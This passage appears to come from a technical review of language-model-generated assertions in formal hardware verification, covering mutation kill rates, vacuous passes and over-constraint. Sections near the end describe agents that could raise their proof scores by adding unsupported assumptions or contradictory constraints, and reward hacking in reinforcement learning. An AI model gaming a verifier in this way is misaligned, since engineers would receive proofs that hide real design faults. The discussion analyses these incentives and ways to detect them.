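A mutant is invalid if its edit makes the circuit meaningless. If the rate is below 85%, the tool passes the survivors to the model, which strengthens the assertions for another round. Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe 85% as a practical minimum rather than a target. *Coverage-Driven RTL Assertion Generation with Formal Exploration and Neuro-Symbolic Refinement* (2026) uses survivors in a similar way and calls the missing checks "uncovered obligations".

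| Design | Best kill rate | Round | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UP8 (processor) | 100% | 1 | instruction-level checks |
| SHA3 (hash function) | 100% | 1 | fully specified datapath |
| FFT (signal processing) | 93.8% | 2 | one survivor, in an inactive branch |
| UART receiver | 90.0% | 1 | survivors only change delays |
| Full UART | 90.0% | 1 | survivors only change delays |
| VGA (display controller) | 90.0% | 2 | improved after one refinement |
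| SDRAM (memory controller) | 36.8% | 4 | no new kills after timing edits |

Six of the seven designs reached 90% to 100%. Four of these did best in the first round, before any refinement, so the evidence that refinement helps comes from very few designs. The samples are also small. A rate of 90% could mean 18 of 20 mutants, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 99% if the mutants were a random sample.

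Krishnamurthy and colleagues attribute the SDRAM result to the length of the search. Some mutations changed the controller's internal timing but caused no observable failure within the 500-cycle bound. More refinement therefore produced no new kills, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that the assertions may not be weak. They class these survivors as "true equivalents", along with edits to delay annotations, which have no effect in RTL-level checking, and edits to code that the preprocessor leaves out.

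The explanation is plausible, but "equivalent" is too strong a word for the timing edits. Suppose a mutation makes the controller refresh its memory too rarely, and the first late refresh would come in cycle 800. A 500-cycle search would miss the fault even though the chip would have it. The paper reports no separate equivalence check on the surviving mutants, so weak assertions could account for some of them. A team with the same result should record such mutants as undetermined rather than remove them from the score.

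A prover that doesn't start from reset can sometimes settle these cases. In *An Efficient Methodology for Mutation-Coverage-Collection of Formal-Property-Checking*, Busch describes a 24-bit counter that must raise an overflow signal. If a mutation flips the counter's top bit, a search from reset may need millions of cycles to reach the failure, but a prover that starts from a larger set of states finds it quickly. However, the failing run may start in a state the circuit never reaches.

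### Grading generated assertions

Researchers also use mutants to compare assertions written by different language models. In AssertLLM2, Wu and colleagues provide 83 open-source designs with their specifications and 20 single-fault mutants of each. They remove equivalent mutants with an equivalence checker. In the main test, the model receives only the specification. Its assertions first run on a reference version of the RTL, and only those that pass are tested on the mutants.

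Wu and colleagues tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three times on each design. They report these single-run averages for the strongest and weakest model on each measure:

| Measure | Weakest model | Strongest model |
|---|---|---|
| Valid syntax | 77.93% | 95.00% |
| Cone of influence coverage | 37.27% | 65.65% |
| Proof core coverage | 9.09% | 23.30% |
| Mutants caught | 5.08% | 11.69% |

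Merging the assertions from all three runs raised the best kill rate to 18.51%. (The paper's text puts the peak in the high-20% range, but its table contains no such value.) Newer models may do better, but the gap between the measures matters more here than how the models rank. These assertions look far better when judged only by cone of influence than when judged by the number of mutants they kill.

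Individual designs can also rank differently depending on the measure used. Assertions for the cipher PRESENT reached almost complete cone and proof core coverage but caught only a moderate share of the mutants. Assertions for the coprocessor `xgate` caught some mutants despite low proof core coverage.

In a second test, the model also received RTL with five faults and had to write assertions that expose them. This helped considerably on PRESENT but reduced the kill rate on larger designs such as `openMSP430`. Wu and colleagues suggest that on these designs, the model may follow the faulty code instead of the specification.

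Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AssertGen*, found similar gaps with their own method for generating assertions:

| Design | Cone of influence | Proof core | Mutants caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| I²C (serial interface) | 98.80% | 98.35% | 31.14% |
| SHA3 (hash function) | 89.61% | 60.79% | 15.35% |
| PicoRV32 (processor) | 62.49% | 32.21% | 23.20% |
| ECG (heart-signal processing) | 99.73% | 23.55% | 8.12% |

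On the I²C design, the proofs used almost all the logic, but more than two thirds of the mutants survived. AssertGen still clearly outperformed two earlier methods, which each caught under 2% of the mutants. Lyu and colleagues do not describe a step that removes equivalent mutants, so some survivors may be harmless. They also argue that assertions usually target certain important properties and don't need a high detection rate. This argument is reasonable for a few assertions added to a larger test plan, but not for a set meant to verify the block on its own.

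*MicroAssert* (2026) reports 100% statement, branch and toggle coverage on five processor designs but only a modest detection rate for injected errors. According to the paper, a complex design may involve millions of injected faults, and an assertion has to capture the exact conditions that trigger a subtle fault. Statement coverage can be complete even if no assertion depends on what the statements do.

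The 90% kill rates from Krishnamurthy and colleagues are not comparable with the 12% from AssertLLM2. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested few designs, and their model had the RTL and could revise its assertions. In AssertLLM2, the model had only the specification, and the designs averaged 2,888 lines. The studies also generated their mutants differently, and a kill rate is useful only for comparing sets of assertions on the same mutants.

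### The cost of running the mutants

Each mutant requires at least one more proof, and often several, because most assertions detect only a few faults. *Proof-based coverage metrics for formal verification* says that mutation metrics require a lot of computation for this reason and proposes an alternative based on the proof itself. Lyu and colleagues left out their largest design, a cryptographic accelerator with over 31,000 flip-flops, because they estimated that testing its mutants would take more than 120 hours.

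Busch describes how the chip maker Infineon handles larger numbers of faults. The tool builds all the faults into one copy of the design, each with its own switch, and assumes that at most one switch is on. The solver can then choose among the faults that remain undetected. If an assertion still passes, it can't detect any of them, so the tool drops it for that set of faults after a single proof. When the design changes, the tool first retries the assertion-fault pairs that previously led to a detection.

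Testing tens of thousands of faults against several hundred properties still takes from days to a few weeks. For sign-off, the team requires the assertions to detect every fault in the code that is reachable and not redundant. Busch says the team accepts exceptions only with a comment and an individual risk analysis.

Debugging the surviving mutants takes further time. Munishwar and colleagues found it more demanding than debugging for other coverage checks, because an engineer has to understand each fault well enough to write the missing assertion. They recommend the method for the last stage of formal sign-off. By then, quicker checks should have removed vacuous passes and obvious over-constraints, which would otherwise show up as surviving mutants.

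### Faults outside the list and errors in the specification

With free inputs, P1, P2 and P5 catch all four mutants, but they miss the incorrect repair `do_push = push && count != 4`, which drops a push even when a simultaneous pop makes room. P1 and P5 apply only to pushes without a pop, and P2 allows the count to fall. P4 would catch this fault, but the perfect score does not show that P4 is missing. Adding a mutant that removed `pop` from the check for full would have revealed the gap.

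Mutation, like the search for dead code, is poor at detecting omissions because a tool can only change code that exists. Suppose the engineer never repairs the original queue, keeps A1, and tests P1, P2 and P5. The queue has no check for full to remove, and the other three mutants each fail an assertion, so the faulty design scores three out of three. Only the trigger cover C2 would still reveal the problem.

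It is also uncertain how well mutants represent real faults. *Covered Is Not Checked* (2026) cites evidence from software testing that mutant detection tracks real-fault detection better than statement coverage does. This supports using mutants instead of line counts, but it doesn't show that catching 95% of mutants means catching 95% of real bugs, in software or in hardware. Wu and colleagues describe their mutants, which are small syntactic changes, as mainly local faults.

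An error in the specification is even harder to expose. If the system needs a queue of eight words but the specification calls for four, the RTL and the assertions both follow the specification, so the proofs pass and the mutants fail as they should. An assertion copied from the RTL has the same weakness. On the original faulty queue, the assertion `do_push == push` passes and catches the mutant that ignores pushes, but it would fail if the fault were fixed. According to MCY, the original design probably contains bugs, so equivalence to it is not evidence of correctness.

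## Assertions and assumptions written by language models

A language model that reads faulty RTL may write assertions that describe the fault. Mali and Karfa show this with a four-bit adder whose designer joined two carry terms with "and" instead of "or". Of the 14 assertions a model wrote from this RTL, only 5 held on the correct adder. A model that works from the specification alone avoids this mistake, but specifications often leave out internal signal names and the exact cycle in which something happens, so its assertions may not fit the design.

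Zheng, Imperial and colleagues (2026) write in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* that access to the RTL makes assertions easier to run but less independent of the designer's errors. They also warn that selecting mainly for successful proofs can favour weak or vacuous assertions.

### From a specification to a set of assertions

The pipeline that Müller, Jha and colleagues describe in *Modular End-to-End Pipeline for Formal Property Verification using Large Language Models* uses the RTL only for its signal names. A language model splits the specification into passages, turns each into a structured description of signals and timing, derives properties in plain language, and writes the assertions. It then replaces the names in the assertions with names from the RTL and gives each match a confidence score. The pipeline drops any assertion that scores below 0.7. JasperGold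 checks the syntax, the model repairs errors, and JasperGold tries to prove the remaining assertions. Vacuity information first appears in the final log, which an engineer has to read.

One of their own examples shows how an assertion can lose its meaning along the way. Here it is for one channel, with the signal renamed `done`:

```systemverilog
// before post-processing: done is high for only one cycle
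$rose(done) |-> ##1 !done

// after post-processing
(done && !$past(done)) |-> ##1 !$rose(done)
```

The second version can't fail on any design, because a signal that is already high can't rise in the next cycle. Müller and colleagues print both versions without commenting on the change. Cover properties for the trigger and the whole sequence would succeed, so only a careful reader or a set of mutants would reveal that the assertion checks nothing.

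They tested the pipeline on two blocks of OpenTitan with three models. Between 83.0% and 95.5% of the assertions with valid syntax affected the design and were not vacuous. The remaining 4.5% to 17% included irrelevant assertions as well as vacuous ones. The run that reached 95.5%, by Gemma 3, covered only 0.9% of the design.

### How many generated assertions are vacuous

Mali and Karfa give the most direct figures, having counted the vacuous assertions from two generators on two designs. AssertionForge links the specification and the RTL in a graph before the model writes anything, and SANGAM searches through alternative drafts.

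| Generator | Design | Assertions | Vacuous | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANGAM | `i2c` | 245 | 72 | 29.4% |
| AssertionForge | `i2c` | 256 | 58 | 22.7% |
| SANGAM | `GA_68` | 180 | 39 | 21.7% |
| AssertionForge | `GA_68` | 224 | 75 | 33.5% |

The paper prints 35.88% for the last row, but its counts give 33.5%. In total, 244 of 905 assertions (27%) were vacuous. Two designs are too few to establish a general rate, but Mali and Karfa also helped develop SANGAM, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad. *SANGAM* (2025) reports 152 correct assertions for an I²C design after checks in JasperGold, but a proof alone doesn't rule out a vacuous pass.

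Mali and Karfa attribute vacuity to signal names that appear in the assertions but not in the RTL. For the adder, a model wrote an assertion that either `tmp` is low or the lowest bit of the sum is the inverse of the correct value. `tmp` appears in the specification but not in the RTL. If the verification setup fixes `tmp` at 0, the assertion passes even though its claim about the sum is wrong. If the tool can choose the value of `tmp`, the assertion fails. Missing names therefore cause vacuity only in some setups, but a script can find them all by comparing the assertions with the RTL before the proof starts.

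### Where the vacuity check happens

*LASA* (Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to propose security properties for the blocks of a chip from summaries of the RTL and the documentation. The same model checks each property for vacuity before translating those that pass into SVA for JasperGold.

The prompt includes nine "vacuity rules" from the research literature, but most of them can't be used to judge a property. Five are statements about computing effort, for example that the time for a vacuity check grows only polynomially with the length of the property. A property can't obey or violate such a statement. One rule does give a test. A part of a property has no effect if checking the property against the design gives the same result whether that part is replaced with true or with false. This test takes two runs of a model checker, and a language model that only reads the property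 has to predict their results.

The instructions also conflict. The prompt requires a property to fail at least one of the nine conditions to count as non-vacuous, but the paper treats a property that violates one of them as vacuous. Its example is an assertion that a counter above 1 decreases by one in the next cycle, which would be vacuous if the counter were stuck at 0 or 1. Whether the counter is stuck depends on the design and the assumptions, so the assertion's text alone doesn't show whether it is vacuous. The text of P1 is likewise identical with and without A1.

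Across eight blocks, the model generated 450 properties, of which Ankireddy and colleagues counted 377 as correct. The model then checked these for vacuity itself and rejected 20, or about 5%, leaving 357. The paper gives no vacuity rate measured by a tool. Discarding the rejected properties can hide a wrong assumption, because a vacuous property such as P1 may be the only sign of it.

*From Language to Logic* (Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar, 2026) describes ProofLoop, a language-model agent that checks its assertions with the formal tool JasperGold. The agent first spends up to six rounds collecting facts about the design, such as which logic drives a signal and how a register resets, and then writes the assertions. If JasperGold proves an assertion or can't decide it, the agent runs JasperGold's vacuity check. If JasperGold reports a syntax error or a counterexample, the model revises the assertion,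 and the process can run for three rounds.

Using Qwen3.5-35B, the agent raised the share of assertions proven from 43.2% to 82.0% on 192 designs from the FVEval benchmark. Mashnoor and colleagues do not report a vacuity rate. A vacuous proof would raise the share of assertions proven unless the check led to a correction. The feedback that they describe consists of error messages and counterexamples, and a vacuous pass produces neither.

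The agent corrected 59.3% of the syntax failures, but only 20 of the 101 specifications with refuted assertions recovered fully. A higher recovery rate wouldn't necessarily be better on a real project, because a counterexample may show a fault in the design. ProofLoop's repairs include changing the trigger or the consequent to match the behaviour observed. Two such repairs would make P1 pass on the faulty queue with free inputs:

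| Revised P1 | Result | Vacuity check |
|---|---|---|
| `push && !do_push && !pop && count == 4 \|=> count == 4` | proven | alarm |
| `push && !pop && count == 4 \|=> count == 5` | proven | no alarm |

The assertion with the narrower trigger passes vacuously, because `do_push` always equals `push` in the faulty design and the trigger never occurs. The assertion with the changed consequent describes the fault exactly, so it passes non-vacuously and would fail once somebody repaired the queue.

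*Verify the Verifier* (Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues, 2026) looks for failing assertions rather than passing ones, to find bugs that a simulation testbench missed. It uses 68 of the 564 faults inserted into four OpenTitan blocks, selected because they changed the outputs during the tests without making any test fail. A language model compares the recorded signals with the specification and lists apparent contradictions. A second model step writes assertions about these contradictions, using the specification and an excerpt of the RTL. A script discards assertions with unknown signal names, and JasperGold tries to prove the rest and runs a cover check on every antecedent.

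An assertion counts as a detection only if it fails on the faulty design, passes on the original, and has an antecedent that JasperGold can reach on the original. Of 167 assertions, 71 met these conditions and 86 failed on the original design. The other 10 were vacuous, undetermined, or proven on both designs. The paper doesn't separate these cases, so the exact vacuity rate is unknown, but it is at most 6%. The method may explain the low rate, since an assertion about an event in a recorded run is likely to have a reachable antecedent.

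The detections confirmed 41 of the 68 faults. A version that received only the specification and signal declarations found 11. A vacuous assertion can make this system miss a bug, but the engineer doesn't take the assertion's pass as evidence that the design is correct.

Of the 86 wrong assertions, the 31 for the pattern generator all came from an error in the documentation, which equates disabling a channel with resetting it. In the RTL, a channel disabled in the middle of a pattern keeps running. Müller and colleagues print the same passage as a sample of their input. A system that revised assertions until they passed would probably hide this contradiction. A real project has no correct original for comparison, so an engineer would have to examine every failure.

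| Paper | Vacuity check | Tested on | Vacuity rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ankireddy and colleagues | the model judges each property before any proof | 8 blocks | none measured; the model rejected 20 of 377 |
| Mashnoor and colleagues | JasperGold, after a proof or an undetermined result | 192 benchmark designs | none given |
| Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues | JasperGold covers every antecedent | 68 faulty versions of 4 blocks | none given; at most 10 of 167 |

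### Assumptions generated with the assertions

A bad assumption can affect every proof in a project, while a bad assertion affects only one result. Some systems generate both. Krishnamurthy and colleagues generate both and use mutants to judge the resulting set. *AI Meets Formal* (Chen, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026), a set of slides from Synopsys, Nvidia and Google, describes GenFV, a commercial tool that writes assumptions and assertions into the same file. One mode automatically corrects syntax errors, tautologies and vacuity.

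Correcting vacuity automatically is risky because the right correction depends on the cause. Suppose a language model has written both A1 and P1, and the tool reports that P1's trigger never occurs. The model could change `count == 4` in the trigger to `count == 3`. The trigger can then occur, and the assertion passes on the faulty queue. A1 is still in force, but there is no longer a vacuity warning to reveal it.

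Generated assumptions are much safer if the verification tool proves them first. GenFV can generate helper assertions, which are statements about the design that make a harder property easier to prove. In assume-guarantee use, the tool proves a helper before relying on it. A5, the assumption that the count never exceeds 4, would be a harmless helper on the repaired queue. On the faulty queue, the tool would refute A5, so it could not hide the overflow.

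Chen and colleagues report three trials at Nvidia. In one, the tool had not decided a property after 12 hours, but proved it in about two minutes using the 26 of 50 helpers that were correct. The other two properties remained undecided, although the search went 10 cycles deeper for each. This approach works only for facts about the design, not for assumptions about an outside sender.

### A request that must recur and must stop

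Cohen and Chibani, in *The RAG-SVA Paradigm Shift in Formal Verification*, try to prevent over-constraint by giving the model a long set of rules. They publish a session in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 follows these rules. The user asks for a check that every `req` eventually receives an `ack`, and adds that `req` is an input and a pulse. The configuration limits "eventually" to 16 cycles.

The resulting file contains one assertion, three assumptions and five covers. One assumption makes `req` fall a cycle after it rises. The code below shows the assertion and the other two assumptions with their covers. In the original, the labels are longer and each statement also has a clock and `disable iff (!rst_n)`.

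```systemverilog
ack_in_16: assert property ($rose(req) |-> ##[1:16] ack);

fair:      assume property (s_eventually req);
fair_hit:  cover property (req);

quiet:     assume property (s_eventually always !req);
quiet_hit: cover property (!req);
```

Both assumptions apply at every clock tick. They conflict in the same way as F1 and F2, the assumptions that pops never stop and that they eventually do. No infinite run satisfies both once reset stays inactive:

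1. `quiet` requires a tick n from which `req` stays low forever.
2. `fair` applies at tick n too, and requires `req` to be high at n or later.

This conclusion comes from reading the published code. Cohen and Chibani don't mention the conflict or report running the file in a formal tool.

Their rules pair every assumption with a cover so that an unreachable cover will reveal over-constraint. These two covers can't reveal the conflict. `fair_hit` needs one cycle with `req` high, and `quiet_hit` needs one with it low, so a finite run with a single pulse reaches both. The other checks in the session don't help because they examine each assumption separately. The user also approves the fairness constraints when asked during the session.

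The test suggested earlier for F1 and F2 would expose the problem. The engineer removes `fair` and asserts its opposite, that `req` eventually stops for good. The tool can prove this immediately, because it is equivalent to the assumption `quiet`.

### What the conflict does to the bounded assertion

The assertion `ack_in_16` is a safety property, since 16 cycles without an `ack` are enough to violate it. The effect of the conflict therefore depends on how the tool treats liveness assumptions when it checks safety properties and covers. Suppose the design never raises `ack`:

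| Where the tool enforces liveness assumptions | `ack_in_16` | `fair_hit` and `quiet_hit` |
|---|---|---|
| neither in safety proofs nor in covers | fails | reached |
| in both | proven | unreachable |
| only in safety proofs | proven | reached |

In the first case, the conflict does not harm this assertion. In the second, the unreachable covers are a warning. In the third, every result looks right although the design never responds. An engineer should look up the tool's behaviour in its documentation, and can also test it by asserting that `req` never rises. This assertion should fail, because `req` is an input that the environment can raise. If the tool proves it, all proofs under these assumptions are meaningless.

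### Forcing the trigger instead of covering it

The assumption `fair` removes runs without a request, which can't make the proof stronger because those runs satisfy the assertion anyway. According to the model's comment, the assumption is there to stop the tool from holding `req` low forever, which would let the assertion pass vacuously. But a proof covers every legal run, including all those in which `req` occurs, and a single unanswered request refutes the assertion.

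The assertion passes vacuously only if no legal run contains a request. If another assumption causes this by keeping `req` low, adding `fair` leaves no legal infinite run. The right test is a cover of `$rose(req)`, which the model's file already contains.

The reason given in the comment for `quiet`, that repeated pulses could restart the obligation to respond, is also mistaken. In SVA, each rise of `req` starts a separate attempt with its own 16-cycle limit, and later pulses don't extend it. A design that starts over at every new request, and so never responds, should fail this assertion unless the specification forbids such requests.

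Fairness assumptions are appropriate in some proofs, as F1 is in the proof that a full queue eventually releases a word. Cohen and Chibani give a similar example in which a design can't proceed while its input `rdy` is low, and they assume that `rdy` eventually rises. That assumption is reasonable for an assertion without a deadline, but it doesn't help prove one with a 16-cycle deadline, because `rdy` could rise after 1,000 cycles and still satisfy it. An assertion with a deadline needs an assumption with its own time limit, taken from the specification. Cohen and Chibani's rules nevertheless call for fairness assumptions whenever a requirement contains the word "eventually", even after the model has replaced that word with a deadline.

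### The rules that do help

Several of the other rules are sound. The most useful one forbids assumptions that restrict the design's outputs. In Cohen and Chibani's example, an arbiter's output `gnt` should stay high for only one cycle, and an engineer must assert this rather than assume it. Their classification also treats the design's internal state as something to check, so it would reject A5.

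Cohen and Chibani also require the operator `strong` around the sequence in assertions without a deadline, such as `req |-> ##[1:$] ack`. By default, SVA treats this sequence as weak, so the assertion fails only if a finite run rules out a later `ack`. No finite run can do that, so the assertion passes on a design that never responds, even though it appears to require an eventual response. Adding `strong` makes endless waiting a violation.

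They also require a comment on every assumption giving its type, justification and risk. In the published file, these comments make the mistakes easy to find. The comment on the assumption that `req` falls after one cycle cites the user's statement that `req` is a pulse. The comment on `quiet` cites the same statement, but that statement limits the length of each request and doesn't require requests to ever stop. The comment on `fair` refers only to what the tool might do. The comments on `quiet` and `fair` both rate the risk as low.

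A1 shows why the justification matters. Written as `count == 4 |-> !push`, it restricts only an input. Its paired cover, a full queue without a push, would succeed and so reveal no problem. It is unclear whether the ban on outputs applies, because Cohen and Chibani describe it once as a ban on outputs in the consequent and once as a ban on outputs anywhere in an assumption. The broader version would reject A1, but also legitimate rules such as "the sender must not push while the `full` output is high". Under the narrower version, A1 would be caught only if somebody compared its justification with the specification. Cohen and Chibani insist that a human stay involved, because their rules can't guarantee that the specification is correct.

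## Agents that can edit the constraints they are judged under

An agent here is a program in which a language model runs the formal tool, reads the counterexample, edits files and repeats the proof until it passes. If the agent may edit both the RTL and the constraints, it can make P2 pass on the faulty queue either by adding the missing check for full or by adding A1, the assumption that nothing pushes into a full queue.

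Suppose the agent's score is the number of proven assertions among P1, P2, P4 (a simultaneous push and pop leaves a full queue full) and P5 (a push without a pop raises the count by one if there is room).

| Change to the faulty queue | P1 | P2 | P4 | P5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | fails | fails | proven | proven | 2 |
| check for full added correctly | proven | proven | proven | proven | 4 |
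| check added, simultaneous pop forgotten | proven | proven | fails | proven | 3 |
| A1 added | proven | proven | proven | proven | 4 |
| push always, push never | proven | proven | proven | proven | 4 |

The correct repair and A1 get the same score, but A1 is the safer choice. An added assumption only removes runs, so it never lowers the score, whereas an RTL edit can break an assertion that used to pass. An agent that attempts the repair but doesn't handle the simultaneous pop scores 3, less than it would get for A1. The contradictory pair in the last row gets the full score on any design.

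Leaving vacuous passes out of the score removes the reward for A1, because the triggers of P1 and P4 can never occur under A1. It doesn't remove the reward for A5, which assumes that the count never exceeds 4. Under A5, all four assertions pass and every trigger is reachable, so none of the passes is vacuous. If the score is a percentage, the agent can also reach 100% by deleting P1 and P2.

### Error, permitted repair and gaming

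If the specification forbids the sender to push into a full queue, A1 was a missing assumption and adding it is a permitted repair. If the specification allows the push and the agent misread it, adding A1 is an error. An agent that adds A1 because doing so raises the score is gaming, whatever the specification requires.

The edited file looks the same whether the agent made a permitted repair, made an error or gamed the score. A reviewer can recognise a permitted repair by comparing A1 with the specification, but needs evidence about the agent to tell an error from gaming. One useful experiment would be to give the agent the same counterexamples twice, once with a score for proven assertions and once without. If it adds more unsupported assumptions when they raise its score, misreading alone doesn't explain the increase.

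### Infineon's agents

Engineers at Infineon have published a series of agents for formal verification. *Saarthi* (Kumar, Gadde and colleagues, 2025) describes the first. One model turns the specification into a verification plan, others write the assertions, and critics review them. The agents then run Cadence's formal tool and fix the assertions that fail. If they can't settle on an assertion after five rounds, a person steps in.

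On a synchronous FIFO, a queue similar to the running example, the tool proved 42.85% of the assertions with a single prompt, and 12.5% of the cover properties were unreachable. With the iterative method, it proved every assertion and reached every cover. Reaching every cover is evidence against a gross over-constraint, such as a pair of contradictory assumptions. But the paper doesn't report what the agents changed between the two results, so corrected assertions, weakened assertions and new assumptions could all have contributed to the improvement.

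The 100% result is also far from typical. In the same paper's benchmark, three models each verified a synchronous FIFO three times, and the share of proven assertions ranged from 7.14% to 50%. Kumar and colleagues report an overall efficacy of around 40%. They acknowledge that the models produce vacuous passes, but they do not count them.

A later version stores the requirements, signals, properties and tool results in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts that the agents can query. *Knowledge Graphs, the Missing Link in Agentic AI-based Formal Verification* (Viswambharan, Radhakrishna and colleagues, 2026) tests it with GPT-5.2 on seven designs. When an assertion fails, one agent classifies the cause as an RTL bug, a property that demands too much, a missing assumption or an incomplete specification. The agents document suspected RTL bugs for repair. For the other causes, a fixing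 agent has three attempts at "adjusting constraints, adding assumptions, or strengthening assertions".

If the agents classify the five-push counterexample as an RTL bug, P2 keeps failing until somebody repairs the queue, but if they classify it as a missing assumption, the fixing agent can make P2 pass at once by adding one.

Strengthening an assertion can't make a failure disappear, because the stronger assertion still fails on the run that violated the weaker one. "Strengthening" may refer to adding conditions to the assertion's trigger, but this makes the assertion weaker.

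| Design | Passed at first | Failures corrected | Passed at the end | Vacuous, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIFO | 17 of 26 | 8 of 9 | 25 of 26 | 0, 1 |
| Lemming | 50 of 51 | 0 of 1 | 50 of 51 | 0, 0 |
| Arithmetic unit | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 0, 0 |
| CIC decimator (signal filter) | 12 of 15 | 0 of 3 | 12 of 15 | 0, 0 |
| Binary search tree | 18 of 34 | 0 of 16 | 20 of 37 | 7, 7 |
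| TTC counter | 30 of 41 | 0 of 11 | 30 of 41 | 2, 2 |
| Register interface | 26 of 42 | 0 of 16 | 32 of 42 | 5, 5 |

The agents corrected 8 of 57 failures. All eight were on the FIFO, which also gained a vacuous property. One of the corrections may have caused this, but the paper doesn't identify the property. It also doesn't report how many corrections were added assumptions, or whether any of them hid a fault. The FIFO's reachable RTL coverage stayed at 88.2%. As with the dead-code comparison, this is evidence against a broad over-constraint but not against one like A1.

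On the register interface, six more properties passed at the end, although the total stayed at 42 and the table shows no corrected failures. Viswambharan and colleagues credit the stage that adds properties to improve coverage, but new properties alone would have raised the total.

The text is also inconsistent with the table. According to the text, the CIC decimator had more vacuous properties than other designs, and refinement improved its pass rate. The table shows 12 passes for this design before and after refinement, with no corrections and no vacuous properties. The text also says that many failing properties of the TTC counter became provable, but the table shows 30 passes throughout.

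Viswambharan and colleagues suggest that many of the first failures came from missing guards, overly strong assumptions or boundary conditions. An overly strong assumption can hide a failure but can't cause one, so they may mean assertions that demand too much. They don't report how many RTL bugs they found or inserted. If the seven designs were correct, the experiment couldn't show how the agents respond to a counterexample caused by an RTL bug.

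Pothireddypalli, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe another version in *Agentic AI-based Coverage Closure for Formal Verification*. Their agents respond to counterexamples by revising "SVAs or RTL constraints as necessary", and an "expert agent" joins each round, partly to avoid over-constraint. The paper doesn't report how many constraints the agents changed or how many changes the expert agent rejected. No person took part in the runs behind the published results.

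Pothireddypalli and colleagues added agents that write properties for uncovered code and tested them on five designs with three models each. Coverage rose in all 15 combinations, but the percentage of properties proven fell in six. On an error-correction block, for example, GPT-5 raised coverage from 70.30% to 92.11%, while the percentage of properties proven fell from 95.65% to 80%. An agent scored only on the percentage proven would have scored higher by not writing the new properties.

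### An assertion that an agent weakened by mistake

Kumar, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Saarthi for AGI*, print an example of an error. The specification requires `o_done` to be low in the cycle after `i_start` is high and `enc_done` is low. The agent's first assertion states exactly this:

```systemverilog
(i_start && !enc_done) |=> !o_done
```

The review step then suggests a change "to avoid false negatives", and the agent adopts it:

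```systemverilog
($stable(i_start) && i_start && !enc_done) |=> !o_done
```

`$stable` is true only if the signal has the same value as in the previous cycle. The new assertion therefore skips the first cycle of every start, so a design that fails only in response to that cycle now passes. If an assumption also limits `i_start` to single-cycle pulses, the trigger never occurs.

The paper marks the final assertion as wrong and uses it to argue for a stricter specification format, under which the agent leaves the trigger unchanged. There is no reason to call the agent's change gaming, because the example involves no failing proof and no score that the change would raise. The example still shows that an agent can hide a fault without changing an assumption.

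None of these Infineon papers reports an agent that weakened a constraint to raise its score, or describes an experiment designed to detect that behavior.

### An agent that repairs the RTL

*FVDebug* (Bai, Bany Hamad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Nvidia that limits its code changes to the RTL. The system turns a counterexample into a graph of which signal values caused which others. A language model examines each value in the graph and must argue both that it is suspicious and that it is not. The system then develops several explanations of the failure and proposes patches. Each patch replaces an exact piece of the existing RTL, and the instructions forbid the model to include assertions in the patch.

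Bai and colleagues tested FVDebug with OpenAI's o3-mini on 38 failures that each had a human-verified fix. The first patch succeeded for 71.1% of the failures, and at least one of the first five succeeded for 86.8%. They judged each patch by applying it to the RTL and rerunning the formal tool, so a patch had to make the failure disappear but didn't have to match the verified fix. The paper describes no further check on the patched design.

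That test would accept a bad patch for the queue. If the agent sets `do_push` to 0, the queue ignores every push, and P1 and P2 both pass under unchanged constraints. Preventing the agent from editing the constraints rules out A1, but the agent can still satisfy weak assertions with a useless design.

A comparison in the paper suggests that a passing patch is weak evidence of a correct diagnosis. A simpler method, which gave the model the signal values in time order without the graph, scored 0.474 out of 1 for its best explanation, but at least one of its first five patches passed for 81.6% of the failures. Giving the model the raw material produced better explanations, scoring 0.783, but passing patches for only 65.8% of the failures. The explanation scores are approximate because a language model assigned them by comparing the explanations with the known answers, but the difference is large.

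FVDebug also produced a good example of a permitted repair. In a proprietary design of about 555,000 lines, a FIFO overflowed during a proof. FVDebug reported that the FIFO kept accepting writes when full because the input requesting them was unconstrained, and it recommended adding a constraint to the formal test environment. A human expert agreed and described the cause as a violation of the credit protocol, in which the sender holds a credit for each free place and may not send without one.

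The first half of that diagnosis also describes the faulty queue exactly, but no credit protocol applies to that queue. An agent or engineer who sees only the RTL and the counterexample can't tell which of the two cases it is.

The paper's sample report on a faulty accumulator shows the same uncertainty. It gives a missing assumption that an input is high as a possible cause, although the fault was in the RTL. FVDebug could only patch the RTL, so it could not have added the assumption.

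### Rewards that a model can earn without doing the task

Researchers who train models on software verification have had to deal with this incentive directly. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If A1 and the correct repair earn the same reward, training reinforces both, so a model can learn to game the verification without any plan to deceive.

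*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) trains models to write specifications for existing programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Callers of a Dafny method must satisfy its preconditions, marked `requires`, and the method must then satisfy its postconditions, marked `ensures`. A precondition has the same effect as an assumption in hardware verification, because the verifier considers only inputs that meet it. No input meets `requires false`, so any postcondition passes.

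SpecRL gives an attempt 0.05 if it contains readable code, 0.15 more if the code compiles, 0.30 more if it verifies, and up to 0.50 more for ruling out wrong results. Under these rules alone, a specification that doesn't constrain the result would score 0.50, while a serious attempt that failed to verify would score 0.20. SpecRL therefore gives zero to any attempt that contains an `assume` statement, changes the program, or consists of a trivial specification such as `ensures true` or `requires false`.

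Part of the reward is for rejecting wrong results, and this part also discourages over-constraint. The researchers run the program on chosen inputs, replace the correct outputs with wrong ones, and count how many of the resulting input-output pairs the specification rejects. For example, a method might return the largest element of an array, or -1 if the array is empty. A specification that requires a non-empty array can't reject any wrong result for an empty one, because it doesn't apply to that input. The model loses reward for every test that its precondition excludes.

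In an experiment with a small model, removing this part of the reward lowered the share of wrong results rejected from 22.24% to 19.11%. Removing only the reward for verification raised the share to 29.42%, but the verifier could prove fewer specifications than before the reinforcement learning. The model had learned to write specifications that rejected many wrong results but that the verifier couldn't prove. Similarly, an assertion that fails on every design would catch every mutant.

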